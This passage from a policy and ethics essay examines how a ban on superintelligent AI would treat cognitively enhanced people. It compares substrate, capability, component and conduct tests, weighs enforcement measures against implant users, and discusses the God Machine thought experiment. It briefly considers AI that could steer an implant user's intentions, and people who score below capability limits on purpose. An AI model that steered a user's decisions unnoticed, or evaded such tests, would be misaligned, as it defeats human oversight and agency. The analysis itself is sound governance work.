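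They grant that an attempt to seize power is a reasonable worry. They think the problem is manageable if the candidates start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. They don't say how to identify such candidates or who would design the institution. They are also unsure whether the plan would work at all, and recommend several other approaches.

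Persson and Savulescu would find Yudkowsky and Soares's central reassurance alarming, because they see human motives as the problem. In their view, evolution shaped those motives for small groups with simple tools, and people still tend to favour their own side. Yudkowsky and Soares compare enhanced humans with AI, while Persson and Savulescu compare them with unenhanced humans. An enhanced human is probably safer than an AI of equal ability, but may still be more dangerous than the same person without the enhancement. Once a ban has stopped AI, rule-writers need the second comparison, which Yudkowsky and Soares address less.

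The length of the ban also matters, because the biggest benefit expected from enhancement is a solution to alignment, which is useful only if someone is allowed to apply it. Under a permanent ban, enhanced researchers could solve alignment completely and the enforcer would still stop them from building AI. Society would have accepted the risk of enhancing them without getting the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

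Their argument applies much better to enhanced brains than to closely coupled systems. If an implant or assistant supplies half of a person's plans, that person's emotions are only partly reassuring.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model makes it easier to see where these writers disagree. Let N be the number of people capable of making a serious attempt to build a forbidden AI, w the share of them who try in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds in spite of the enforcer. Then:

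Yearly risk ≈ N × w × s

Suppose that 10,000 people are capable, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in any given year, and 1% of attempts succeed. There would be an attempt about every ten years, and the risk would be 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. If enhancement multiplied the number of capable people by ten, there would be about one attempt a year, and the risk over a century would rise to 63%. Better defence would have to cut the success rate from 1% to 0.1% to restore the original risk. Halving the success rate would leave the risk over a century at 39%.

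All of these inputs are invented. John Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a similar model, which multiplies the number of people able to end civilisation by the yearly chance that each of them does it. He estimates the number of people from the number of authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, but he has to assume the yearly chance.

The number of capable people is also the easiest term to estimate for enhancement, because a small change in average ability greatly changes how many people are at the top of the range. The table assumes that IQ is normally distributed and that enhancement raises people's scores without changing the spread.

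| Who is enhanced, and by how much | People above IQ 145 | People above IQ 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of people, by 7 points | 1.03 times as many | 1.05 times as many |
| Everyone, by 7 points | 4 times | 6 times |
| 1% of people, by 30 points | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1% of people, by 50 points | 6 times | 81 times |

Parents who chose among ten embryos using the best genetic score a company has announced could expect their child's IQ to be about seven points higher. If only one family in a hundred did this, the number of exceptional people would hardly change. If every family did, or if a few people gained 30 to 50 points, the number could easily rise by enough to matter. The figures for IQ 160 are uncertain because tests are inaccurate so far from the average. Nobody knows what IQ a person would need to build a superintelligence in secret.

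That requirement could also fall. About 43 times as many people have an IQ above 145 as above 160, so a published method that lowered the requirement from 160 to 145 would add more capable people than most of the enhancements in the table. An AI assistant that supplied the missing ideas could have the same effect. Regulators worried about the number of capable people should therefore control dangerous methods and AI systems before embryos.

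There is very little evidence about the share of people who would try to build advanced AI under a ban. Thousands of researchers work openly on it today, and many of them have heard the warnings, but their work is legal and well paid. Nobody knows how many would continue in secret against an enforcer that could destroy their equipment. Most of the philosophical dispute is about this share. Harris, and Carter and Gordon, give reasons to expect that better thinking would reduce it, while Persson and Savulescu doubt that it would fall far enough by itself. Benson-Tilsen lists reasons it might rise. The first people to use a controversial enhancement may be unusually willing to break rules, and hostility from others could make them more so.

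The success rate is equally uncertain, since no AI enforcer exists to test. Enhancement could raise or lower it. Suppose building a forbidden AI takes ten separate steps and a capable person has a 50% chance of getting through each one. The chance of completing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If enhancement raised the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance would be about 0.6%, six times as high. Defenders would then have to offset both that increase and the larger number of capable people.

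In *Who Should We Fear More*, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson model biological attacks as a similar chain of steps. When an attack takes many steps, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor such as a government, even though weak actors are far more common. When it takes only a few, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. If the same holds for AI, the enforcers of a ban that keeps chips scarce and methods secret should worry mainly about enhanced people who work for a state or a large company. They would have more reason to worry about enhanced individuals working alone once somebody had published most of the steps.

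More intelligence would help the defence too, but perhaps not in proportion. If each inspection team misses 80% of attempts, ten independent teams would together miss only 11%. But ten teams of enhanced inspectors who grew up together and think alike might miss nearly as many as one team would. Benson-Tilsen has a related concern that the first large group of amplified people could all make the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them.

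### What this means for the rule

A policymaker convinced by Persson and Savulescu would slow the spread of powerful enhancements or attach conditions to them, and would look for ways to make people less willing to misuse their abilities. Savulescu and Persson later imagined a God Machine that would intervene when someone was about to do something gravely wrong. Fenton and Harris would want the policymaker to count the discoveries and lives lost because of each restriction.

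Supporters of amplification disagree about who should get it. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access, partly because he thinks selecting recipients would be unfair and unworkable, and partly because a technology that only a few people have could help them escape everyone else's control. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a small, carefully chosen team. An enforcer could supervise a team much more easily than a whole generation, but an attempt to seize power also seems most likely to begin in a team.

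The case for interfering with modest enhancement is weak. Stimulants add very little, and an enormous number of people would have to use embryo selection, as clinics now offer it, to change how many people could build a superintelligence. An enforcer that can cope with today's best researchers could probably cope with slightly more of them. Policing stimulants and embryo selection would also harm many people for a tiny reduction in risk.

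Gains of 30 to 50 points are harder to judge. The enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares call "modest" belongs in this group, because it would produce minds beyond Einstein's and is modest only compared with superintelligence. The number of exceptional people could rise many times over, and no society has experience governing so many. The best argument for allowing such gains is that genetic methods come with a two-decade delay, during which the enforcer could watch the first small group grow up and see whether its members were wiser or merely cleverer before many more were born.

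The reassurance about human motives does not extend to minds beyond the range of human ability, because nobody has ever observed what such a mind wants. A closely coupled system could also pass that range much faster than a child could grow up. Its owner might install a new model overnight, so the enforcer would not have twenty years to observe how the person develops.

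## Choosing the test that separates permitted from prohibited

A rule for enhanced people could be based on what the person and their equipment consist of, what they can do together, what the machine can do by itself, or what they actually do. To compare these rules on equal terms, suppose the ban's drafters chose a set of AI research tasks and permitted any AI that scores below a line just above the best score any unenhanced person had reached when the ban began.

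### Four rules and the evidence they need

A substrate test sets a capability limit for artificial computing systems but none for people. Enforcers only have to find out what a system is made of, which a scanner can often show in minutes. Nobody has to take an exam or hand over their messages, so this is the cheapest of the four tests to enforce and the least intrusive.

A substrate test has trouble with systems that combine living and machine parts. If any machine part makes the whole system artificial, a genetically selected researcher who scores above the capability threshold would become a prohibited AI when she received a cochlear implant. If any living brain makes the whole system human, a company could exempt a data centre by connecting a volunteer's brain to it. The test could also miss minds that are grown rather than manufactured. *The legal personhood of human brain organoids*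 describes a system of human-derived neurons and silicon chips that learned to play a simple video game. Engineers might one day build a powerful successor almost entirely from living cells.

A capability test prohibits any person, machine or combination of the two from exceeding a set limit on ability. This rule addresses the danger most directly, but the enforcer has to measure performance, and anyone who wants to score below the limit can give wrong answers on purpose. The score also depends on which devices the person has switched on during the exam.

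If the drafters set the line at an IQ of 160 instead of the best unenhanced score, roughly 260,000 people alive today would be above it without any enhancement, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution that far out. With a measurement error of 4 points, someone whose true score was 155 would also score above the line about one time in ten. The test would miss a mediocre engineer who had stolen a finished design for a superintelligence and only had to run it. Groups would also be hard to classify, because a large university can do far more research than its best professor. A capability test that covered groups would probably prohibit the university, while one that ignored them would permit any number of linked experts.

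Under a component test, the enforcer tests the machine part of a coupled system by itself, never the person, and permits the system if the machine stays below the line. The enforcer needs access to the device and its software, and a way to run them without the user. That is easy for an assistant in a data centre but may be impossible for a speech decoder trained on one man's neurons, which does nothing useful without his signals. The test would wrongly prohibit a patient's speech system if its software used a very capable model merely to choose between similar words. It would also miss an expert and an AI that pass the line only together, as in the earlier example of the research projects.

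A conduct test prohibits anyone or anything from taking steps towards building a superintelligence. The enforcer has to watch what people do, including the chips they buy and the experiments they run. The enforcer already has to watch unenhanced researchers this way, so the test adds less surveillance than it seems to. The test would wrongly prohibit harmless work that resembles AI development, such as designing efficient chips for implants. It wouldn't cover a superintelligence that nobody set out to build, such as a network whose members each upgraded their own implants for their own reasons. The drafters would also need another test to define superintelligence, because nobody can enforce a rule against building one without knowing what it is.

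### The same six cases under each rule

The table assumes that the healthy expert and the permitted AI cross the line together, though neither does alone. It also assumes that the approver's AI would cross it alone, and that the owner approves the AI's decisions mainly so that a human has formally made them. None of these people has yet tried to build a superintelligence.

| Case | Substrate | Capability | Component | Conduct |
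|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student on modafinil | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Person born after strong genetic selection | Permitted | Prohibited if above the line | Permitted | Permitted |
| Paralysed patient with a speech implant | Permitted, but perhaps inspected as an AI | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Healthy expert whose implant links to a permitted AI | Unclear | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted |
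| A thousand such experts linked together | Unclear | Prohibited | Permitted, unless the linked machines count as one | Permitted, unless linking them counts as building |
| Person who approves nearly all of an AI's decisions | AI prohibited | Prohibited | AI prohibited | Unclear who is acting |

The student is easy to classify, and the genetically selected person is hard to classify only under the capability test. By the earlier estimate, five rounds of laboratory selection would add about 36 IQ points. That would put roughly one in 18 of the people selected this way above an IQ of 160, compared with one in 32,000 of the general population. A capability limit of 160 would permit most of these people and prohibit the rest because of a choice their parents made.

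The capability and component tests differ most in how they treat a healthy expert paired with an AI. Under the capability test, the enforcer would have to prohibit the pair even though the expert and the AI are each legal separately. Under the component test, it would accept the pair's extra ability and rely on the expert to use it well. The earlier arguments about motives give some support to the component test, but less if the AI supplies many of the plans.

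With today's implants, a thousand linked experts would resemble a research institute with a good messaging system, since people can express only about 10 bits a second however they communicate. Direct links between brains exist only as a proof of concept, according to Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*. But somebody could deliberately try to build such a group. *GPT is all you need* proposes a "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence made up of people and AI agents working together continuously. Anyone who set out to build a superintelligent one would violate the conduct test, while a thousand colleagues who formed the same arrangement without intending to might not.

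The component test works best for the approver, who contributes almost nothing, so the enforcer can learn nearly everything it needs to know by testing the AI alone. The conduct test is harder to apply, because when the AI plans a purchase of chips and the person clicks "yes", the purchase could be blamed on either.

### Whether the machine is part of the person

To judge the expert, the enforcer has to decide what counts as one system. Philosophers have argued about a similar question for almost thirty years. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) compares three people who must judge whether a shape on a screen will fit into a socket. One turns the shape in her head, another presses a button that turns it on the screen, and the third has a neural implant that turns it as fast as the computer would. Clark and Chalmers think all three are doing much the same kind of thinking. In practice,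 players of the video game *Tetris* often press a button to turn a shape just to find out whether it fits. A quarter turn takes them about 0.3 seconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about a second in their heads.

Clark and Chalmers derive from such cases what philosophers call the parity principle, which holds that a process should count as thinking outside the head if it would count as thinking inside it. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the information he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, so the notebook is part of his mind.

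Clark and Chalmers don't count every object a person uses as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook meets four conditions: he nearly always consults it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he trusts that information automatically, and the information is there because he once accepted it as true. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. A notebook he often left at home would be a weaker case.

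Clark and Chalmers reject the boundary between person and machine that substrate and component tests depend on. If they are right, those tests look arbitrary, and an enforcer has no good reason to treat an AI inside the skull differently from the same AI on a phone. Their view favours a capability test applied to the person and the AI together.

Applied to AI assistants, however, their conditions pick out the wrong people. An expert who checks every suggestion doesn't trust the AI automatically, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a person who uses a language model well is consulting it, not extending their mind with it. It also identifies automatic trust as the main way teams of people and AI fail. The approver, who accepts nearly everything, is much closer to Otto, although the approver has not previously accepted the AI's new decisions. The AI therefore comes closest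 to counting as part of a person's mind when that person contributes least. If a drafter combined this idea with an exemption for human minds, the exemption would end up covering the AI.

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) offers three criteria that an enforcer might find easier to observe: the AI and its user adapt to each other, the AI does the same job as the user's own thinking, and the two causally affect each other. It argues that the preconditions are already visible in areas such as scheduling and communication. An enforcer could look for evidence of the criteria in usage records, but a good calendar assistant might meet all three, so they would be poor evidence of danger.

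In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the approach by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Two things can interact closely without either being part of the other. A motor nerve, for example, makes a muscle contract but is not part of it.

Adams and Aizawa hold that whether something thinks depends on the processes inside it. They propose that those processes must involve meanings that don't come from social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people agree about what words mean, while a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. On this view the expert thinks and the notebook does not, however often the expert opens it. If the AI is likewise a tool, it makes sense to examine it separately, which favours a component test.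 A substrate test also fits, since Adams and Aizawa hold that thinking happens in brains and, as far as the evidence shows, nowhere else.

Some of that evidence is now out of date. To show that brains and consumer electronics process information differently, Adams and Aizawa listed things that brains could do and the devices couldn't, including handling language, recognising faces in varied conditions and driving cars. Machines now do all three. Adams and Aizawa could reply that machines still do them differently, but that would hardly reassure an enforcer worried about results. They also concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so an enforcer couldn't test whether a given process qualifies.

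Later supporters of the extended mind dropped the requirement that a tool should do what a brain does. As *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains, they think a tool can contribute something different, so long as the resulting process would not be the same without it. This describes the expert and the AI better than the comparison with Otto's notebook does. It also shows why nobody can divide the credit between them. In the earlier example, removing either the AI or the expert cuts the pair's success rate from 81% to 27%. By that measure each contributes 54 points, for a total of 108, which is more than the 81 they achieve together.

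Zed Adams and Maher take a middle position in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits a fallacy, but they think cognition spreads across a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it expresses. The expert and the AI might meet this condition if they check and correct each other's work, though probably not if the expert just clicks "yes" without reading. This view suits a conduct test, because the enforcer of such a test has to hold somebody responsible for an act.

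An enforcer can judge the danger without settling the debate. The expert and the AI can be dangerous together whether or not they share a mind, just as two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone. The debate matters more for what the enforcer may do next. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI merely supports someone's reasoning, anyone who disrupts that support needs a justification in proportion to what the person loses.

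### How military lawyers classify a soldier with an implant

Military lawyers already face a version of this problem. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. "Means of warfare" is broader than "weapon" and includes the systems that deliver an attack. A new missile plainly needs this review, but lawyers disagree about whether an enhanced soldier does. The question is becoming practical because countries including the United States and China are field-testing BCIs, according to *Warfare at the Speed of Thought* (Gielas, 2025).

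Lin, Mehlman and Abney (2013), in *Enhanced Warfighters*, make a case for reviewing the soldier as a weapon. An army would have to review an armed rhinoceros before sending it into a city, because the animal might charge at a child. It would also have to review a robot. A long series of cyborgs, each with one more artificial part, could connect an ordinary human to the robot, and nobody can say where in the series the human becomes a weapon. Lin and colleagues admit that this may not prove much, because nobody can say exactly when a man becomes bald either, but they suggest that it would be simpler to regard the soldier as a weapon all along.

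The equivalent under an AI ban would be a capability test for every mind, enhanced or not. The enforcer would not have to decide where the person ends and the machine begins, but the ban would apply to everyone on Earth.

Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner (2016), in *Soldier 2.0*, argue that an enhanced soldier is not a weapon, because lawyers can still distinguish the person from the technology. A drug that a state gives its own troops is not a weapon, since it doesn't injure the enemy. An artificial arm that fires ammunition is a weapon, and a neural interface that controls armed drones is a means of warfare. They are in effect applying a component test, though they don't call it that. They accept that future technology may make the person and the technology harder to separate.

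Koecke (2025) argues in *Merging man and machine* that brain-controlled weapons have already made it harder to separate the user from the tool. An enemy can fire a captured rifle but can't use a captured brain-controlled gun without the operator's brain. Koecke concludes that the soldier is part of the weapon system, and so a means of warfare, but keeps the legal status of a combatant. The argument from capture seems too broad, because a pistol with a fingerprint lock is also useless to an enemy, and nobody thinks its owner is part of it. The dual status is more useful, because it would let an enforcer judge the expert and the AI as one system while still treating the expert as a person.

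Koecke then reviews two designs for an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In one, the soldier finds a target through the vehicle's camera and fires by imagining the press of a button. In the other, the soldier watches a rapid series of images, and the gun fires as soon as the computer detects the brain's response to a target. That response comes 250 to 500 milliseconds after the soldier sees the image, before the soldier is aware of it. Koecke finds the second design unlawful because nobody can meaningfully control it. The designs differ in how much control the soldier has. None of the four tests for an AI ban measures that control directly, although it is the main difference between the expert and the approver.

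Even asking the person may not establish whether they were in control. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), a conference report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that some systems could shape or even trigger a soldier's intentions and reduce the soldier to a conduit. Mantellassi and Madziwa add that operators might not be able to tell a machine's input from their own thoughts. An approver with an implant could therefore sincerely claim to have made a decision that the AI had prompted.

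Lawyers have not settled how Article 36 applies to an instrument that is partly human. Mahaseth (2026) still raises the question in *Means Methods and Machines*, and the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans?* quotes scholars who describe enhanced warfighters as "simultaneously weapon and wielder". Weapons review is also milder than enforcing an AI ban. A state reviews its own equipment, ideally before anyone uses it, considers how soldiers would normally use it, and must not field it if it fails. The enforcer of an AI ban would be judging somebody else's implant, possibly years after the surgery.

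### Combining the tests

Drafters could use two tests so that each makes up for some of the other's mistakes, but they would have to decide whether to prohibit systems that fail either test or only those that fail both. Suppose each test wrongly catches 1% of harmless systems and misses 10% of dangerous ones, and that the mistakes are unrelated. If failing either test is enough, the enforcer misses only 1% of dangerous systems but wrongly catches about 2% of harmless ones. If a system has to fail both, the wrong catches fall to 0.01%, but the misses rise to 19%. These figures are invented, and real tests would probably share some of their mistakes.

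Under MIRI's definition, a system is a superintelligence only if it fails both a substrate test and a capability test. The healthy expert's case is therefore unresolved until the enforcer decides whether the pair is an AI.

Combining a component test with a conduct test, and prohibiting whatever fails either one, handles the six cases better. The enforcer would prohibit any machine above the line and stop anyone, enhanced or not, from building one. The student, the genetically selected person and the patient could live as they liked. The expert could keep the permitted AI but couldn't use it to build a forbidden one, and the approver would lose the AI. The conduct test also needs a definition of what nobody may build, which the component test would provide.

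Capability could then be a reason to investigate rather than prohibit. If a small group with implants suddenly produced more AI research than a large laboratory, the enforcer could examine the group's machines and projects more closely. Some naturally gifted people would be inspected despite having done nothing wrong, but that is a much smaller mistake than imposing an unnecessary prohibition.

The thousand linked experts remain a problem because each machine is below the line and perhaps no member has committed a prohibited act. The enforcer could count all the linked machines as one component, much as MIRI's draft adds up linked chips, but the machines might still score badly without the experts who supply the ideas. A limit on how many people may link their implants would be easy to check but somewhat arbitrary, since the same thousand people could work for one company and share the same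 AI through their phones. Limiting the speed of the links makes more sense, because a group whose members communicate no faster than people talk is hard to distinguish from an ordinary institute, while much faster links would create a new kind of group.

A machine that works only with its owner's brain is also difficult to test. The enforcer could feed it recorded brain signals, which would show what the software adds to those signals, but not what it can do with a person who has spent ten years adapting to it and responds to its output in real time.

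The conduct test is also hard to apply to implants, because it depends on a difference between thinking about something and doing it. An unenhanced researcher who imagines a forbidden training method has done nothing until she writes it down or runs it. If her implant can start a computation as soon as she intends it, very little separates the thought from the act. The UNIDIR report raises the same concern about weapons, where a system might act on a background thought the soldier never meant to carry out. Drafters could require a deliberate confirmation before an implant starts any large computation, which would slow the user down slightly and give the enforcer an act to judge.

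Gradual replacement is a harder case. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* notes that, on many accounts, an implant that works as part of the brain becomes part of the person, like any other organ. Suppose a woman with a degenerative brain disease receives a series of implants, each taking over a function as it fails. *HYBRIDMINDS* reports the philosopher Michael Pauen's view that such a substitution is not a problem in itself if the implant does the same job as the original brain process, though he thinks this would be very difficult to achieve. After the last operation she would have no brain tissue left, and the component test would apply to all of her. She would pass as long as her abilities stayed the same. The test's main attraction is that it never judges a person, but if she later upgraded her memory and scored above the line, the enforcer would have to prohibit her.

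## Deciding what the enforcer may do to a person

An inspector who finds a prohibited AI in a data centre can seize the chips, switch off the system and delete its weights. None of this injures a person, and a court can compensate the owner if the inspector was wrong. For the woman whose implants have gradually replaced her brain, seizing the hardware would require surgery, switching it off would probably kill her, and deleting its contents would destroy her memories. A ban could prohibit both systems, but the enforcer would need separate rules for what it may do in each case.

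### Six measures, from mild to severe

The enforcer's mildest option is to control suppliers so that nobody can buy a dangerous enhancement. The enforcer can also license devices, for example by approving an implant for medical use and checking each software update. If someone already has an implant or an assistant, the enforcer can limit the AI it connects to without changing the person's brain or hardware. More severely, the enforcer can monitor the user, disconnect them from the machine, or confine them.

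Human rights law already ranks interferences in a similar way. Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, explains that more severe interferences need stronger reasons, so sticking a needle into someone without consent is easier to justify than operating on them without consent. Ligthart thinks the same applies to the mind. A person can think about an argument and reject it, but has little control over an electric current in the brain, so direct interference generally needs a better reason than persuasion does. An interference is even harder to justify if it causes psychological harm.

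The measures work very differently on the four kinds of enhancement.

| Measure | Drug | Selected or edited genome | Implant | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control suppliers | Effect fades once supplies run out | Works only before birth | Prevents new implants but may strand existing users | Prevents new models |
| License | Prescriptions | Clinics and their methods | The device and each update | The model |
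| Limit the linked AI | Nothing to limit | Nothing to limit | Leaves the implant working | Leaves a weaker assistant |
| Monitor the user | Blood or urine tests | Projects and purchases | Device records, perhaps brain signals | Conversations |
| Disconnect | Same as withholding the drug | Impossible | Switch off or operate | Close the account |
| Confine | Hardly ever useful | Possible, but the person did not choose the genome | Possible without surgery | Hardly ever useful once the AI is gone |

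The order is only approximate. Checking what chips someone buys is milder than taking away an assistant they have worked with for twenty years, but recording their brain signals day and night could easily be worse.

Once a genetically selected child has grown up, the enforcer could reduce her ability only by damaging her brain, which no plausible reading of human rights law would allow. The enforcer could still watch what she does, as it watches other researchers, and restrict her if she starts building something forbidden. A drafter who wants to prevent genetic enhancement therefore has to do so through clinics, two decades before anyone knows whether the children are dangerous.

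### The patient who wanted to keep her implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had lived with severe epilepsy since she was three. According to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, she was 49 when researchers recruited her in 2010 for a trial of an implant from the company NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software trained on each patient's recordings monitored it for signs of a coming seizure. A handheld device gave a warning, and Leggett took medication in time. She had been having about three seizures a month and had none during the two-year trial.

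NeuroVista then ran out of money, and the implant's battery was designed to last only three years. Leggett tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage for it. She was the last participant to give hers up. Her seizures came back, and years later she still said of the device, "It was a part of me."

In *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Gilbert, Ienca and Cook draw on interviews with one participant over six years. With the implant, she felt more capable and more like a continuous person. After its removal, she suffered lasting distress because she had lost that sense of herself. They believe this is the first reported case of its kind.

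Leggett's is only one case, and she lost an effective treatment along with the feeling that the device was part of her. A healthy person who lost an enhancement would not start having seizures. Other participants reacted quite differently to the same device. Hannah Galvin's implant went off almost constantly (Medical Xpress, 2023). Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the trial's 15 patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017). Four felt more confident or more in control, one ignored the warnings, and one became depressed because the device was always beeping. Only one said that it had become her. An enforcer could not tell from an implant's model how much removing it would hurt someone.

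Leggett's case also shows that a person can be made to accept an operation that nobody ordered. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, point out that she would have come to harm if she had kept an implant that nobody maintained. They argue that this violated her freedom to control her own mental processes, whether or not the device was literally part of her mind. An enforcer that closed down an implant company could put thousands of people in her position without acting against any of them directly, even though controlling suppliers looks like the mildest measure. If it stops new sales, it should at least make sure that existing users can still get batteries, repairs and safety updates.

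Ienca would go further, according to the Star-Telegram: if an implant can become part of a person, he thinks nobody should remove it without consent except for medical reasons. An enforcer could usually accept that rule, because most of a healthy user's extra ability would come from the linked AI, which the enforcer could limit without surgery.

But the argument could also extend to the AI. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* suggests that if an implant is part of someone's mind, the right to mental integrity may protect the implant itself. If a model in a data centre does part of that person's thinking, its owner could claim the same protection for the model. A drafter who accepts Clark and Chalmers' view of the mind would then need a reason to limit even the linked AI. The danger of superintelligence could be reason enough, since mental integrity is usually a right that states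 may limit. But the enforcer would have to show the limit was necessary.

Surgery has physical risks too. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study*, which covers the BrainGate implant, reports that five participants chose to have their electrode arrays removed after more than a year. Three of the operations had no complications. In one participant, a small piece of brain tissue came out with the array, but caused no ill effects. In another, the surgeon judged it unsafe to remove the full length of the wires.

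*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications and found that doctors remove brain and spinal implants mostly for medical reasons, above all infection. Removal can be dangerous. A few people with Parkinson's disease nearly died in intensive care after losing the stimulators that controlled their symptoms. An enforcer who ordered a removal would be asking surgeons to expose the patient to these risks for somebody else's benefit.

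Zhao and Lin (2026) argue in *Consent in flux* that even if people agree before the operation that the enforcer may later remove the device, their consent can lose its authority. People may understand the surgery when they sign, but they can't yet know what it is like to live with the implant and depend on it. Zhao and Lin would ask them again at intervals and treat leaving a trial as a separate decision from giving up the device.

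That works well in medicine, where the user's interests come first, but an enforcer could hardly let dangerous users stay connected just because they had changed their minds. A licence could instead require the implant to keep its basic functions when the enforcer cuts off the linked AI, so the enforcer would have much less need for anyone's consent to surgery. The question is becoming more urgent because China approved an invasive brain-computer interface for routine clinical use in March 2026.

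### The God Machine

All these measures act on a person's equipment or movements. Savulescu and Persson have imagined a machine that would act on decisions instead. They first described their God Machine in 2012, four years after warning about the perils of cognitive enhancement, and defended it in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016). They don't expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to test whether people have a good reason to dislike the idea.

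The God Machine monitors the mental states of every person on Earth and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It intervenes only to prevent gross wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide to commit one, or has just decided to, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because interfering with freedom is itself bad and only preventing a greater harm can justify it.

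Persson and Savulescu borrow the basic idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. They think you still deserve praise for deciding to do right for your own reasons, even if a mechanism in your brain would have stopped you from deciding to do wrong. In their view, the mechanism played no part in your decision because it never operated. Similarly, someone who happily stays in a room without knowing the door is locked stays there freely.

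Harris, who had argued that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong, disagrees. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he argues that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. If officials secretly cancel your passport, you have lost something even if you never travel. Many seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they have to. If the God Machine swapped the pills for sugar, they would lose that choice even if they never came to want it.

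*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (Pugh, 2017) helps explain the disagreement by separating the freedom to choose an act from the freedom to carry it out. In the novel *A Clockwork Orange*, a violent young man undergoes a treatment that makes him sick whenever he tries to hurt someone. He can still choose violence, but he can't act on the choice. The God Machine prevents the choice itself. On Pugh's reading, Harris thinks responsibility also requires that a person's choices make a difference to the world. Under the God Machine, an intended victim survives no matter what the would-be murderer would have chosen.

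Harris compared the machine to slavery and said that it would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that he exaggerates, since people could still learn from minor wrongs, and laws also restrict freedom without making anyone a slave. They accept that the machine goes further than a law, which people can break. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their earlier argument that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss.

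Harris is right that an unused freedom has value, but Persson and Savulescu are surely right that the freedom to torture a child has very little. The freedom to build a superintelligence also has very little value if the result would kill everyone. Most people would never miss it. They would have much more reason to object to a machine that took that freedom away by reading their every thought.

Persson and Savulescu's reply on privacy is weak. They point out that billions of people are comfortable with an all-knowing God, and suggest that perhaps nobody has a right to privacy. But believers trust God to be good, and people can't trust a machine in the same way. They respond that a God who lets people torture children may not be trustworthy either, but that gives nobody a reason to trust the machine.

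Sparrow had already raised a political objection in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013). He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. The God Machine has the same kind of power over everyone, since the techniques it uses to prevent murder could control any other decision. Sparrow also expects that real technologies for changing behaviour would do more harm than good. An authoritarian government could use them to make people docile, which is probably easier than making them good. He also questions whether people who are too irresponsible to handle existing technology would handle this one responsibly.

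In a 2016 article that doesn't mention Sparrow, Persson and Savulescu answer Harris's question about who would review the machine. They suggest regular review by a democratically elected assembly, which could decide borderline cases, for instance by prohibiting a permitted act that had become common and harmful. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would stay permanently on a black list, and others would stay permanently on a white list. If members of the assembly were about to move an act off either list, the machine would stop them. Persson and Savulescu justify this by pointing out that Hitler came to power democratically.

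Review by an assembly partly answers Sparrow, because people who can control a power are less at its mercy. The locked lists weaken this answer, because a legislator who decided, for good reasons, that an entry was wrong would be made to change her mind or forget the idea. Nobody could then tell whether the assembly still agreed with the lists. Harris also worries that a machine able to think for itself could reason its way to new interventions. He imagines one that concludes that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and makes all future children blind and unable to feel sexual pleasure.

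The God Machine's most useful feature for an AI ban is that it responds to people's intentions and ignores their abilities. It would never stop a genetically selected genius from studying mathematics or a patient from upgrading an implant. It would in effect apply a conduct test to people's intentions, before they had acted. Tegmark's Gatekeeper comes close to this when it erases researchers' progress from their memories.

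An enforcer that read intentions could leave nearly all enhanced people alone, but it would have to read the minds of everybody, including people with no enhancements. No existing technology can do this without a device on or in each person's head, so a ban adopted partly out of worry about brain implants could end up requiring one for everybody. The enforcer would also have to recognise a forbidden project in the mind of someone who sincerely thought it was safe.

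### What the law protects in 2026

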